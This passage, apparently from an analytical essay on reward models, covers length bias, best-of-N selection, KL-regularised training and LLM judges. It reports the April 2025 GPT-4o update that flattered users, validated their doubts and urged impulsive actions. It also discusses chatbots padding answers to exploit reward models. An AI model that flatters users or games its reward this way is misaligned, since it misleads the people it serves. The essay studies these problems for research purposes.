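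Wu also reports that every corrupted reward model's own scores kept rising with N, which gave a false impression of progress. But the highest of 64 scores will nearly always be higher than the highest of 8, even if the scores are random. The judge was also a reward model whose scores correlated with length, so its scores don't show how people would have rated the selected responses.

### How far optimisation moves a chatbot

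In full training, the developer adjusts the language model itself. A standard goal is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's responses have moved from the starting model's, and is zero when the two are identical. β sets the size of the penalty. The ideal solution makes each response more or less likely according to its reward r:

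new probability = old probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a short proof that the solution maximizes the goal. Substituting the formula into the goal gives β × log Z − β × KL(trained model, solution). Training can't change the first term, and the second is highest when the trained model equals the solution.

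Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = w·x, and the features of the starting model's responses follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The matrix contains the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair.

1. The old probability of a response with features x is proportional to exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).
2. Training multiplies this by exp(wᵀx/β).
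3. Completing the square gives another Gaussian, proportional to exp(−½ (x − μ − Σw/β)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ − Σw/β)).

The spread of the features stays the same, and their average moves by

shift = Σw / β

Take accuracy and length, each measured in standard deviations, with a correlation of 0.7 between them. If the reward model gives accuracy a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.3, and β is 1, the shifts are:

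accuracy: 1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 1.21

length: 0.7 × 1 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.00

After training, the average response is as long as the 84th-percentile response was before. Yet a weight of 0.3 is mild, since a response that is one standard deviation longer wins only 57% of otherwise even comparisons. Halving β would double both shifts.

The weight on length accounts for less than half of the added length. Accuracy alone accounts for 0.7 of it, because the starting model's accurate responses tend to be long. A chatbot's answers can therefore become much longer even if raters don't care about length and the reward model gives it no weight, so longer answers after training are weak evidence of a bias in the ratings.

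| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Change in accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.51 | 0 |

The weight on length even increases accuracy in this example, partly because it makes the total reward stronger, which moves the model further from its starting point. If the developer removed the weight on length and lowered β until the KL divergence was the same as before, accuracy would rise by 1.23 standard deviations and length by 0.86. At equal KL divergence, then, the unwanted weight lowers accuracy by 0.02 and increases length by 0.14, which is not much harm.

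The harm could be much greater if the correlation between accuracy and length weakened. The derivation assumes that their correlation stays at 0.7 however far training goes, but a real chatbot can learn to pad its answers, which raises length without improving accuracy. Real training also stops short of the ideal solution, and real rewards aren't weighted sums of two features.

Removing a bias can have side effects for the same reason. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against a public reward model and subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the length penalty changed neither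 confidence nor accuracy.

The shift formula suggests why this might happen. A penalty on length also reduces traits that tend to accompany long answers and increases those that tend to accompany short ones. Accuracy could fall because correct answers need some detail, and confidence could rise because hedging adds words.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction removed a bias or replaced it with another, so developers also have to examine what the trained model writes. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their correction only on fixed responses.

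### Agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of the shift formula that doesn't assume Gaussian features. The average of any property of the responses changes by that property's covariance with exp(r/β) in the starting model's responses, divided by Z. When β is large, this change is close to the property's covariance with the reward, divided by β. Under the Gaussian assumptions, that simpler expression is exact for any β.

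For a yes-or-no property such as agreeing with a false belief, the change also depends on how often the starting model does it. If every agreeing response scores one point higher than every correction and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7. A model that agreed half the time would then agree 73% of the time, but one that agreed 2% of the time would agree only 5% of the time. The same bias in the reward model therefore does less harm to a chatbot that already gives the right answer most of the time.

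Shapira and colleagues measured the bias toward agreement with factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The agreeing responses got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

They then used best-of-N selection on responses from an ordinary chatbot. As N grew, the chosen response agreed with the user more often on questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. Optimisation therefore made the chatbot more truthful on most questions and less truthful on a large minority. The experiment supports the third premise, but not the claim that raters caused the bias. The researchers didn't examine the ratings behind these reward models, and Bharadwaj and colleagues'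 results show that a reward model can acquire a preference its raters didn't have.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

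The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The shift formula allows for this because it adds the weights from different rewards. If the primary reward gives agreement a weight of −0.3 and the new one gives it +0.5, the total is +0.2, and a chatbot that had been learning to agree less would start learning to agree more.

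OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not prevent the sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and launched. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it.

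The case shows that what users approve of can conflict with what a developer has written down. OpenAI thinks training on user approval contributed to a serious change in behaviour, but the case is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update also changed memory and added newer data, among other things, and OpenAI's account doesn't include a test of the thumbs data alone.

It shows even less about raters' criteria. The people who clicked thumbs up were users reacting to their own conversations, not raters following instructions, and OpenAI doesn't report asking them what they valued. They may have enjoyed the flattery and been willing to say so. OpenAI also doesn't explain what its primary reward was made from. If that reward came partly from raters' comparisons, those comparisons discouraged sycophancy on balance.

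In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The gap between short-term and long-term approval is different from the gap between what people say they value and what they choose. A person may approve of a flattering answer when she reads it and a month later regret having trusted it, and a questionnaire completed on the day she read it might not reveal that either.

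### What the ratings are for

Whether a gap between stated and revealed criteria counts as an error depends on why the developer wanted ratings. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. Under extension, raters apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under evidence, raters help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. Under authority, raters have a right to decide, as representatives of the public. The third column of the table applies these definitions to length.

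| Role | What settles the question | When a weight on length is an error | Coyne's example of a suitable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would have chosen | When the designers wouldn't reward length themselves | Choosing the chatbot's tone |
| Evidence about facts | The truth | When raters rely on length more than it predicts the truth | Checking a medication dose |
| Evidence about a community | What its members think | When the raters' taste for length isn't typical of the community | Judging whether song lyrics are offensive |
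| Authority | The raters' decision | When the raters were unrepresentative, or didn't know what they were deciding | Deciding whether to take a stance on a disputed election |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because Ouyang and colleagues said they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. They also favoured raters who agreed with them. The relevant stated criteria are therefore the designers' instructions, not a rater's own priorities. Those instructions warned against rambling, so a reward for padding would be an error. However, the designers' own preferences may also differ from their instructions. If they read the longer answers and preferred them, the mistake would be in the instructions.

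In Coyne's view, Anthropic's early work on HH-RLHF comes closer to treating raters as evidence. The researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement. If raters are evidence about facts, giving weight to length can be appropriate. In the lens model, a rater who can't check an answer should rely on length to the extent that it predicts accuracy, so removing the weight completely would discard useful information. But the right weight can change during training. Once a chatbot has learned to write long answers to everything, length no longer predicts accuracy well.

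If raters are evidence about what a community thinks, their statements and their choices are both imperfect measures of its views, and neither automatically takes priority. A conflict between the two is a reason to collect better data. The raters should be representative of the community. Low agreement between them isn't a sign of poor work, since people in a community disagree.

If raters have authority, their verdict stands even when the designers disagree with it, but it may still be unclear what they decided. Someone who picks the more enjoyable of two answers hasn't been asked how a chatbot should treat everyone. Coyne suggests asking raters directly, for example whether the system should be able to produce a given response. A group of raters with this authority resembles a small legislature, and legislatures mostly decide by agreeing on rules. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional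 AI, in which a representative body chooses written principles and a language model applies them. This gives authority to people's stated criteria rather than their choices between responses.

OpenAI seems to have treated thumbs-up ratings as evidence rather than as decisions it had to follow. It wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly was its responsibility, and it withdrew the update even though the users who tested it had liked it. If those users' ratings had carried authority over the model, OpenAI would have needed a better reason to overrule them than its own view that the answers were too flattering.

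Raters' stated and revealed criteria may differ because their role is unclear. Coyne points out that raters told to check that responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgement. A rater might answer a questionnaire according to her own values and then rate responses according to what she thinks the company wants. Her statements and choices would then differ, even though both were sincere.

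### Choices or statements

The best argument for trusting choices is that people make them with real answers in front of them. On a questionnaire, a rater can mark every attribute as important because she doesn't have to trade one off against another. When she picks one response over another, she has to decide how much accuracy matters relative to clarity or detail. Her choice can also reflect qualities that she recognises but can't describe, which is one of the main reasons for using human feedback. Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests that her explanation of a choice may be a theory about people in general rather than a report on herself.

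Some evidence suggests that people's choices are a better guide to what they want than stated criteria. In PRISM-X, participants preferred the models trained on people's ratings to the model that received written descriptions of them, though partly because the preferred models gave longer answers. People who consistently choose detailed answers may just like detail, and a developer who overrides their choices in favour of stated criteria risks paternalism, especially if the criteria are the developer's own.

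The strongest reason to trust raters' stated criteria is that their choices include mistakes they would want to correct. If a rater picks a confident wrong answer because she doesn't know it is wrong, training on that choice produces more such answers, which she never wanted. Her statement that accuracy matters describes what she was trying to choose. Stated criteria can also cover qualities, such as safety, that rarely differ between the responses being compared.

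Optimising against a reward model strengthens the case for using stated preferences, because a choice is evidence only about responses similar to the ones compared. PRISM participants compared very short answers, but the weight their choices put on length would push training towards much longer ones, until the KL penalty or something else in the reward stopped it. A stated preference for accuracy is safer to extrapolate, because people who want accurate answers will rarely find one too accurate.

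If a developer estimates that a rater gives longer answers several extra points at the same accuracy, the developer could show her examples and ask whether she stands by those scores. If she says that she likes the detail, then length is one of her criteria and her original list was incomplete. If she says that she thought the longer answers were more accurate, and they weren't, then by her own account the reward model is learning from a mistake. Her answer would still have the usual limits of self-report, but it would be about specific scores she had given rather than attributes in the abstract.

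## Ways to build stated criteria into training

A developer can build stated criteria into training by asking raters to score each criterion separately, changing how raters make their choices, or having a language model judge by written criteria. The developer still has to decide how much each criterion counts, either by setting the weights directly or by fitting them to past choices. Fitting tends to bring back the preferences the developer wanted to correct.

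### Scoring each criterion separately

Raters score every response on several named attributes, and the developer trains a model to predict each score from the text. A weighted sum then turns the predictions into a single reward:

reward = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × correctness + w₃ × coherence + ...

This assumes that raters can tell the attributes apart, and that a strength on one can make up for a weakness on another.

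*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on an older Nvidia dataset than the one with 6,400 raters. Raters scored two responses to each prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which response was better and by how much, and wrote a justification. The same pairs could therefore train both a model that predicts scores and one that predicts choices.

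The guidelines told raters to judge responses on instruction-following, correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order of priority. Raters had to look up facts they were unsure of, penalise verbosity, and pick the shorter response if everything else was equal. But in two of the guidelines' worked examples, the longer response is preferred and credited for its extra information, so a rater could easily have concluded that the more detailed response is usually better.

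A weighted sum can reproduce a strict order of priority if the weights fall steeply enough. With four criteria scored in whole numbers from 0 to 4, weights of 125, 25, 5 and 1 are steep enough. A one-point lead on the first criterion is worth 125, and the largest possible lead on the other three combined is worth 4 × (25 + 5 + 1) = 124. But a one-point mistake in the first score also outweighs any lead on the other three.

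Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar verdicts on each pair, a method also used for Nvidia's later dataset. They dropped the pairs on which even those three were far apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between raters rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but mostly because the researchers had removed the disagreements, so the rise doesn't show that raters understood the criteria in the same way.

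All the reward models in the table started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| What the model learned to predict | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| All five attribute scores, combined with weights | 92.4 |
| The helpfulness score only | 93.0 |
| Choices, with the standard Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Choices, with the loss scaled by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| The helpfulness score, then choices with the scaled loss | 93.7 |
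| A written justification, then a verdict | 88.1 |
| The verdict only, using the same kind of model | 90.0 |

The scaled loss multiplies the standard one by 1, 2 or 3, so a pair counts three times as much when raters called one response "much better" as when they called it "slightly better". With that change, predicting choices worked about as well as predicting scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the ratings matters less than using all the information in them. Training on both choices and scores worked best, probably because choices can distinguish between responses with equal scores. Raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness score.

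The four attributes besides helpfulness added nothing detectable. Nobody stated how much each attribute should count. Instead, the researchers tried weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the combination that did best on RewardBench, the same test on which they report the result. The search included a weight of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for everything else, so it could not have made the combined score worse than the model's own helpfulness score. The 0.6-point deficit must come from training one model to predict five attributes, or from chance, which is plausible on a test of 2,985 items.

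That isn't a strong argument against separate scores, because RewardBench tests whether a model picks the better response, not whether it uses the intended criteria to do so. Separate scores let a developer see how much verbosity counts towards the reward and change it, which the other models in the table don't allow.

A model trained to write a justification before its verdict scored 1.9 points lower than one trained to give only the verdict. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns why one response is better more effectively on its own than by copying people's explanations. They caution that they had only about 6,600 examples, which raters wrote with little guidance. Raters may also have written down reasons other than the ones that decided their choices.

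The researchers also had a language model classify what the justifications discussed. About 61% mentioned correctness and 24% verbosity, but only 6% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness, and 1% mentioned agreement with the user or similarity to the user's style. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidance kept raters focused on substance, but it shows only that raters wrote about substance, as the guidelines had encouraged. A rater swayed by a friendly tone would probably not have mentioned it, and might not have been aware of it.

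Training a chatbot against the best of these reward models made its answers 27% longer on average, from about 1,730 to 2,200 characters, although the guidelines required raters to penalise padding. Wang and colleagues think the extra text was useful, because the chatbot also improved on a test that corrects for length. They may be right, since training can lengthen answers simply because the starting model's good answers were long. But GPT-4-Turbo judged that test, so the result doesn't show that the raters would have approved of the extra text.

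### Whether a halo undoes the separation

The same raters scored the attributes and made the choices, so their overall impression of a response may have influenced its attribute scores (a halo effect). The gap in helpfulness scores between two responses correlated 0.90 with the strength of preference. That correlation alone is unsurprising, because "helpful" is close to an overall verdict. A halo effect would be a bigger problem if it influenced the scores for narrower attributes such as correctness.

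In the running example, the rater's overall verdict has a standardised coefficient of 0.431 on accuracy and 0.098 on length, so length gets 23% as much weight as accuracy. Suppose the developer asks her for a separate accuracy score, and she adds half of her overall impression to it:

accuracy score = accuracy + 0.5 × (0.431 × accuracy + 0.098 × length) = 1.216 × accuracy + 0.049 × length

If the developer rewards only this score, length gets 4% as much weight as accuracy. This remaining length preference comes from the halo, and it is much smaller than the 23% in the overall verdict. A stronger halo would bring the figure closer to 23%, where the accuracy score would just duplicate the verdict.

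The effect of length is harder to remove when a rater mistakes length for accuracy, because she gives longer responses higher accuracy scores. Putting all the weight on those scores still leaves that effect in. Telling her to look up the facts should help more than giving her another rating scale.

Language models that score attributes also have trouble judging accuracy. *JudgeProfile* asked 21 of them to compare pairs of responses on 87 attributes, one at a time. When two models disagreed about which response was better overall, they still agreed on 83.6% of the attribute comparisons on average. They agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Separate scores can therefore be quite reliable for most attributes but poor for factual accuracy, the attribute people say they care about most.

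### Changing how raters judge

Another approach is to keep collecting choices but influence how raters make them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues) tested three ways of doing this. Participants compared short paths that a delivery vehicle took across a grid, rather than AI responses. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained a point for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules beforehand, so the researchers could calculate which path each participant should choose under a given criterion.

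The two criteria were partial return, the number of points the vehicle had gained by the end of the path, and regret, how far its moves fell short of the best possible ones. A vehicle that collects two coins while driving away from its destination may do better on partial return but worse on regret.

The researchers showed some participants each path's value on the criterion. They taught others to apply the criterion, with practice and feedback. For a third group, they only reworded the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table gives the share of choices that matched the criterion, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers tried to influence.

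| Intervention | People per group | Points gained | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the values | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teaching the criterion | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teaching it on one task and testing on another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing participants the values had a large effect, even though nobody told them to use the values. This method requires knowing the right answer, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. For AI responses, the nearest equivalent would be showing a list of verified errors beside each response.

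Teaching worked about as well on the original task. But the researchers also gave the taught groups a more specific question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so part of the gain may come from the question's wording. Teaching people to judge decisions didn't carry over to a new task, perhaps because it was tiring. Those participants found it harder to stay focused than the ones who had learned to count points. Raters applying a long list of criteria to many pages of text might have the same difficulty.

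Rewording the question is by far the cheapest option. It produced a gain of about 10 percentage points on one criterion and none on the other. The paper's summary reports a small gain on the second criterion, but the share of matching choices fell slightly. In a version of the task with random events, rewording had no significant effect on that share for either criterion.

These effects are less certain than their p-values suggest. Each participant in the smaller experiments judged about 50 pairs, and the tests count choices rather than people. With nine or ten people in a group, two or three unusual participants could account for much of a difference.

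Most of the interventions also improved the learned reward functions. The exception was teaching people to count points on the original task. Their choices matched the criterion much more closely than the control group's, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of that criterion, partial return. Choices based on it may not contain enough information to recover the reward. Raters can therefore apply a criterion faithfully and still produce data that trains a worse reward function.

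The researchers wanted to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. Afterwards, they asked the taught participants how often they had agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.3 among those taught to judge decisions but only 4.2 among those taught to count points, so the second group was applying a rule that it only partly accepted. Teaching raters a rule is fine if their job is to extend the designers' judgement to new cases, but it defeats the purpose if the developer wants to learn what the raters themselves think or has given them authority to decide.

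### Written rubrics and language-model judges

A language model can also apply the criteria. The developer puts them in a prompt as a rubric, along with two responses, and asks the model for a verdict on each criterion and an overall verdict. The overall verdicts serve as preference data. This method assumes that the model can judge each criterion and that its overall verdict follows from those judgements.

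*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) examined the second assumption with Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares chatbots' answers to 500 difficult questions with those of an older GPT-4 model. Each judge was asked to rate completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and to give an overall preference. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with chatbots' overall scores was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

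Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges implicitly reweight the criteria they are given. The researchers expected equal weights, but the prompt didn't ask for them, so the judges weren't disobeying an instruction. The correlations are also a poor measure of weight because they compare whole chatbots, and a good chatbot tends to do well on several criteria. Safety scores were nearly the same for most chatbots, which limits how much they could contribute. A judge might also form an overall view first and then give a matching style score, which would be a halo effect rather than a preference for style.

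Their second experiment is more informative because it changed the responses. The researchers altered all of the top-scoring chatbot's answers in the same way and had a judge score them again.

| Change to the answers | Fall in the chatbot's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, with unusual words removed | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Rewritten in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

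The table doesn't put the criteria on a common scale because the changes differ in size. One wrong fact, for example, is a smaller change than a new tone throughout. The judge, a small 2024 model called GPT-4o mini, may also have missed some of the errors, and stronger models may well catch more. But the preference data would be the same whether the judge missed errors or detected them but gave them little weight, and a reward model trained on that data would penalise errors only lightly.

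### What schematic adherence can show

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) uses schematic adherence, a measure from earlier work by Feuer and others. It is the share of variance in a judge's overall verdicts that the judge's own criterion scores can explain, calculated as the R² from regressing the verdicts on the scores, with added terms for curves and interactions. The paper converts this into a measure of bias, √(1 − R²). An R² of 0.74 gives a bias of 0.51, and an R² of 0.10 gives 0.95.

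A low R² could mean that the verdicts depend on something outside the rubric, such as length, or that the judge is inconsistent. If its verdicts on the same responses correlate at only 0.5 from one run to the next, criterion scores from a separate run can't explain more than half the variance, even if the judge uses only the rubric.

Similar responses lower the R² too. Suppose a judge has an R² of 0.74, and the analyst switches to a set of responses whose criterion scores vary half as much. The explained variance falls from 0.74 to 0.185, while the unexplained variance stays at 0.26:

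R² = 0.185 / (0.185 + 0.26) = 0.42

The judge hasn't changed, so a low value can't by itself show that the judge ignored its rubric. It also doesn't show whether the verdicts were right.

A high R² in a regression of a judge's verdicts on its criterion scores doesn't guarantee that the judge follows the rubric's stated weights. A judge that decided everything on style would have an R² of 1 on any rubric that included style, even if the rubric gave correctness the most weight. So would a judge that reached its verdict first and then filled in the criterion scores to match. To check whether a judge follows the stated weights, the analyst has to compare them with the regression coefficients.

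In the 2026 paper, Feuer and colleagues limit the effect of bias by pulling a judge's scores towards a central value and adding random noise. This makes small differences between chatbots look less meaningful, but it doesn't change what the judge rewards. With GPT-4o mini, the adjusted scores correlated almost perfectly with the original ones, so if style had determined the original ranking, it would also determine the adjusted one.

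### Stating the weights or fitting them

A developer who doesn't trust a judge's overall verdict can use a formula to combine the judge's criterion scores instead. *JudgeProfile* leaves each judge's comparisons on the 87 attributes unchanged and uses logistic regression to find the weights that best predict the labels in each of 17 datasets. Agreement with held-out labels rose for all 21 judges, from an average of 66.5% to 72.0%. With 256 labels per dataset, fitting the weights also beat fine-tuning for all four judges tested with both methods.

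They also compared fitted weights with a rubric, using six attributes for both:

| Judge | No rubric | Rubric | Fitted weights | Advantage of fitting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | 66.83% | 68.58% | 1.75 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | 68.14% | 70.94% | 2.80 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | 73.33% | 73.26% | −0.07 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.91% | 68.07% | 70.69% | 2.62 |

Fitting did better on three of the four judges, but the rubric also came from past choices, so the result doesn't compare stated criteria with revealed ones. For every judge and dataset, the researchers chose the six attributes with the largest weights when fitted to the labels. The rubric named these attributes without fixing how much each should count. The researchers measured success by agreement with the labels, most of which record preferences, and weights fitted to preferences should be good at predicting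 them. They didn't test whether the selected responses were better by anyone's stated standards.

Fitted weights also depend on who or what produced the labels. Preferred responses tended to be more verbose than the rejected ones in Nectar, a dataset of AI preferences, but less verbose in a dataset with benchmark labels. A developer who fits weights to either dataset builds in that dataset's tendency, perhaps without meaning to.

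Asking people for weights avoids this. One way is to have them compare the criteria two at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other. Suppose a rater says that accuracy is three times as important as clarity, clarity is twice as important as layout, and accuracy is four times as important as layout. Her first two answers imply six rather than four, so no set of weights fits all three exactly. A common compromise is to take the geometric mean of each criterion's ratios, counting 1 for its comparison with itself:

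- accuracy: (1 × 3 × 4)^(1/3) = 2.29
- clarity: (1/3 × 1 × 2)^(1/3) = 0.87
- layout: (1/4 × 1/2 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.50

Scaled to add up to 100%, these give accuracy 62%, clarity 24% and layout 14%. The comparisons force her to make trade-offs, which PRISM's sliders did not, and contradictions between her answers show how settled her priorities are. But "three times as important" means little unless she knows the size of the improvements she is comparing. Removing a dangerous error matters more than tidying a paragraph, but correcting a date by one day may not. The developer should ask about specific improvements, such as going from one serious error to none, and define the scores in the same terms.

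The rater in the running example says that accuracy matters most. But if half the variance in the accuracy scores is noise, as it might be with crowdworkers or a weak judge, the weights fitted to her ratings are 0.206 for accuracy and 0.298 for length. The resulting reward gives length more weight, even though the developer asked about accuracy and measured it separately. Setting the weights directly, to 1 for accuracy and 0 for length, would prevent this.

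Fitted weights may still do better at first. The table shows how closely each reward, computed with the noisy accuracy scores, correlates with the true accuracy of the responses.

| Weights | Correlation when long answers tend to be accurate (0.7) | Correlation when length is unrelated to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stated: accuracy only | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fitted to her ratings | 0.81 | 0.40 |

As long as longer answers are more accurate, length compensates for some of the noise in the accuracy scores. The fitted weights would therefore do better than the stated ones in an evaluation on the original responses. Once the chatbot learns to pad its answers, length no longer indicates accuracy, and the fitted reward becomes much worse than the stated one.

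Including length when fitting the weights, then setting its weight to zero when scoring new responses, works better than leaving it out of the regression. The remaining criteria then keep the relative importance that her choices gave them. Leaving length out is less reliable because, if the developer also scores completeness or detail, those attributes will take over some of its weight.

This approach, like correcting a reward model with counterfactual pairs, is appropriate only if length shouldn't count for its own sake. A rater who keeps asking for shorter answers has also stated a criterion, and the weight on length for such a rater should be negative. In PRISM, participants' requests for shorter answers matched how they scored length.
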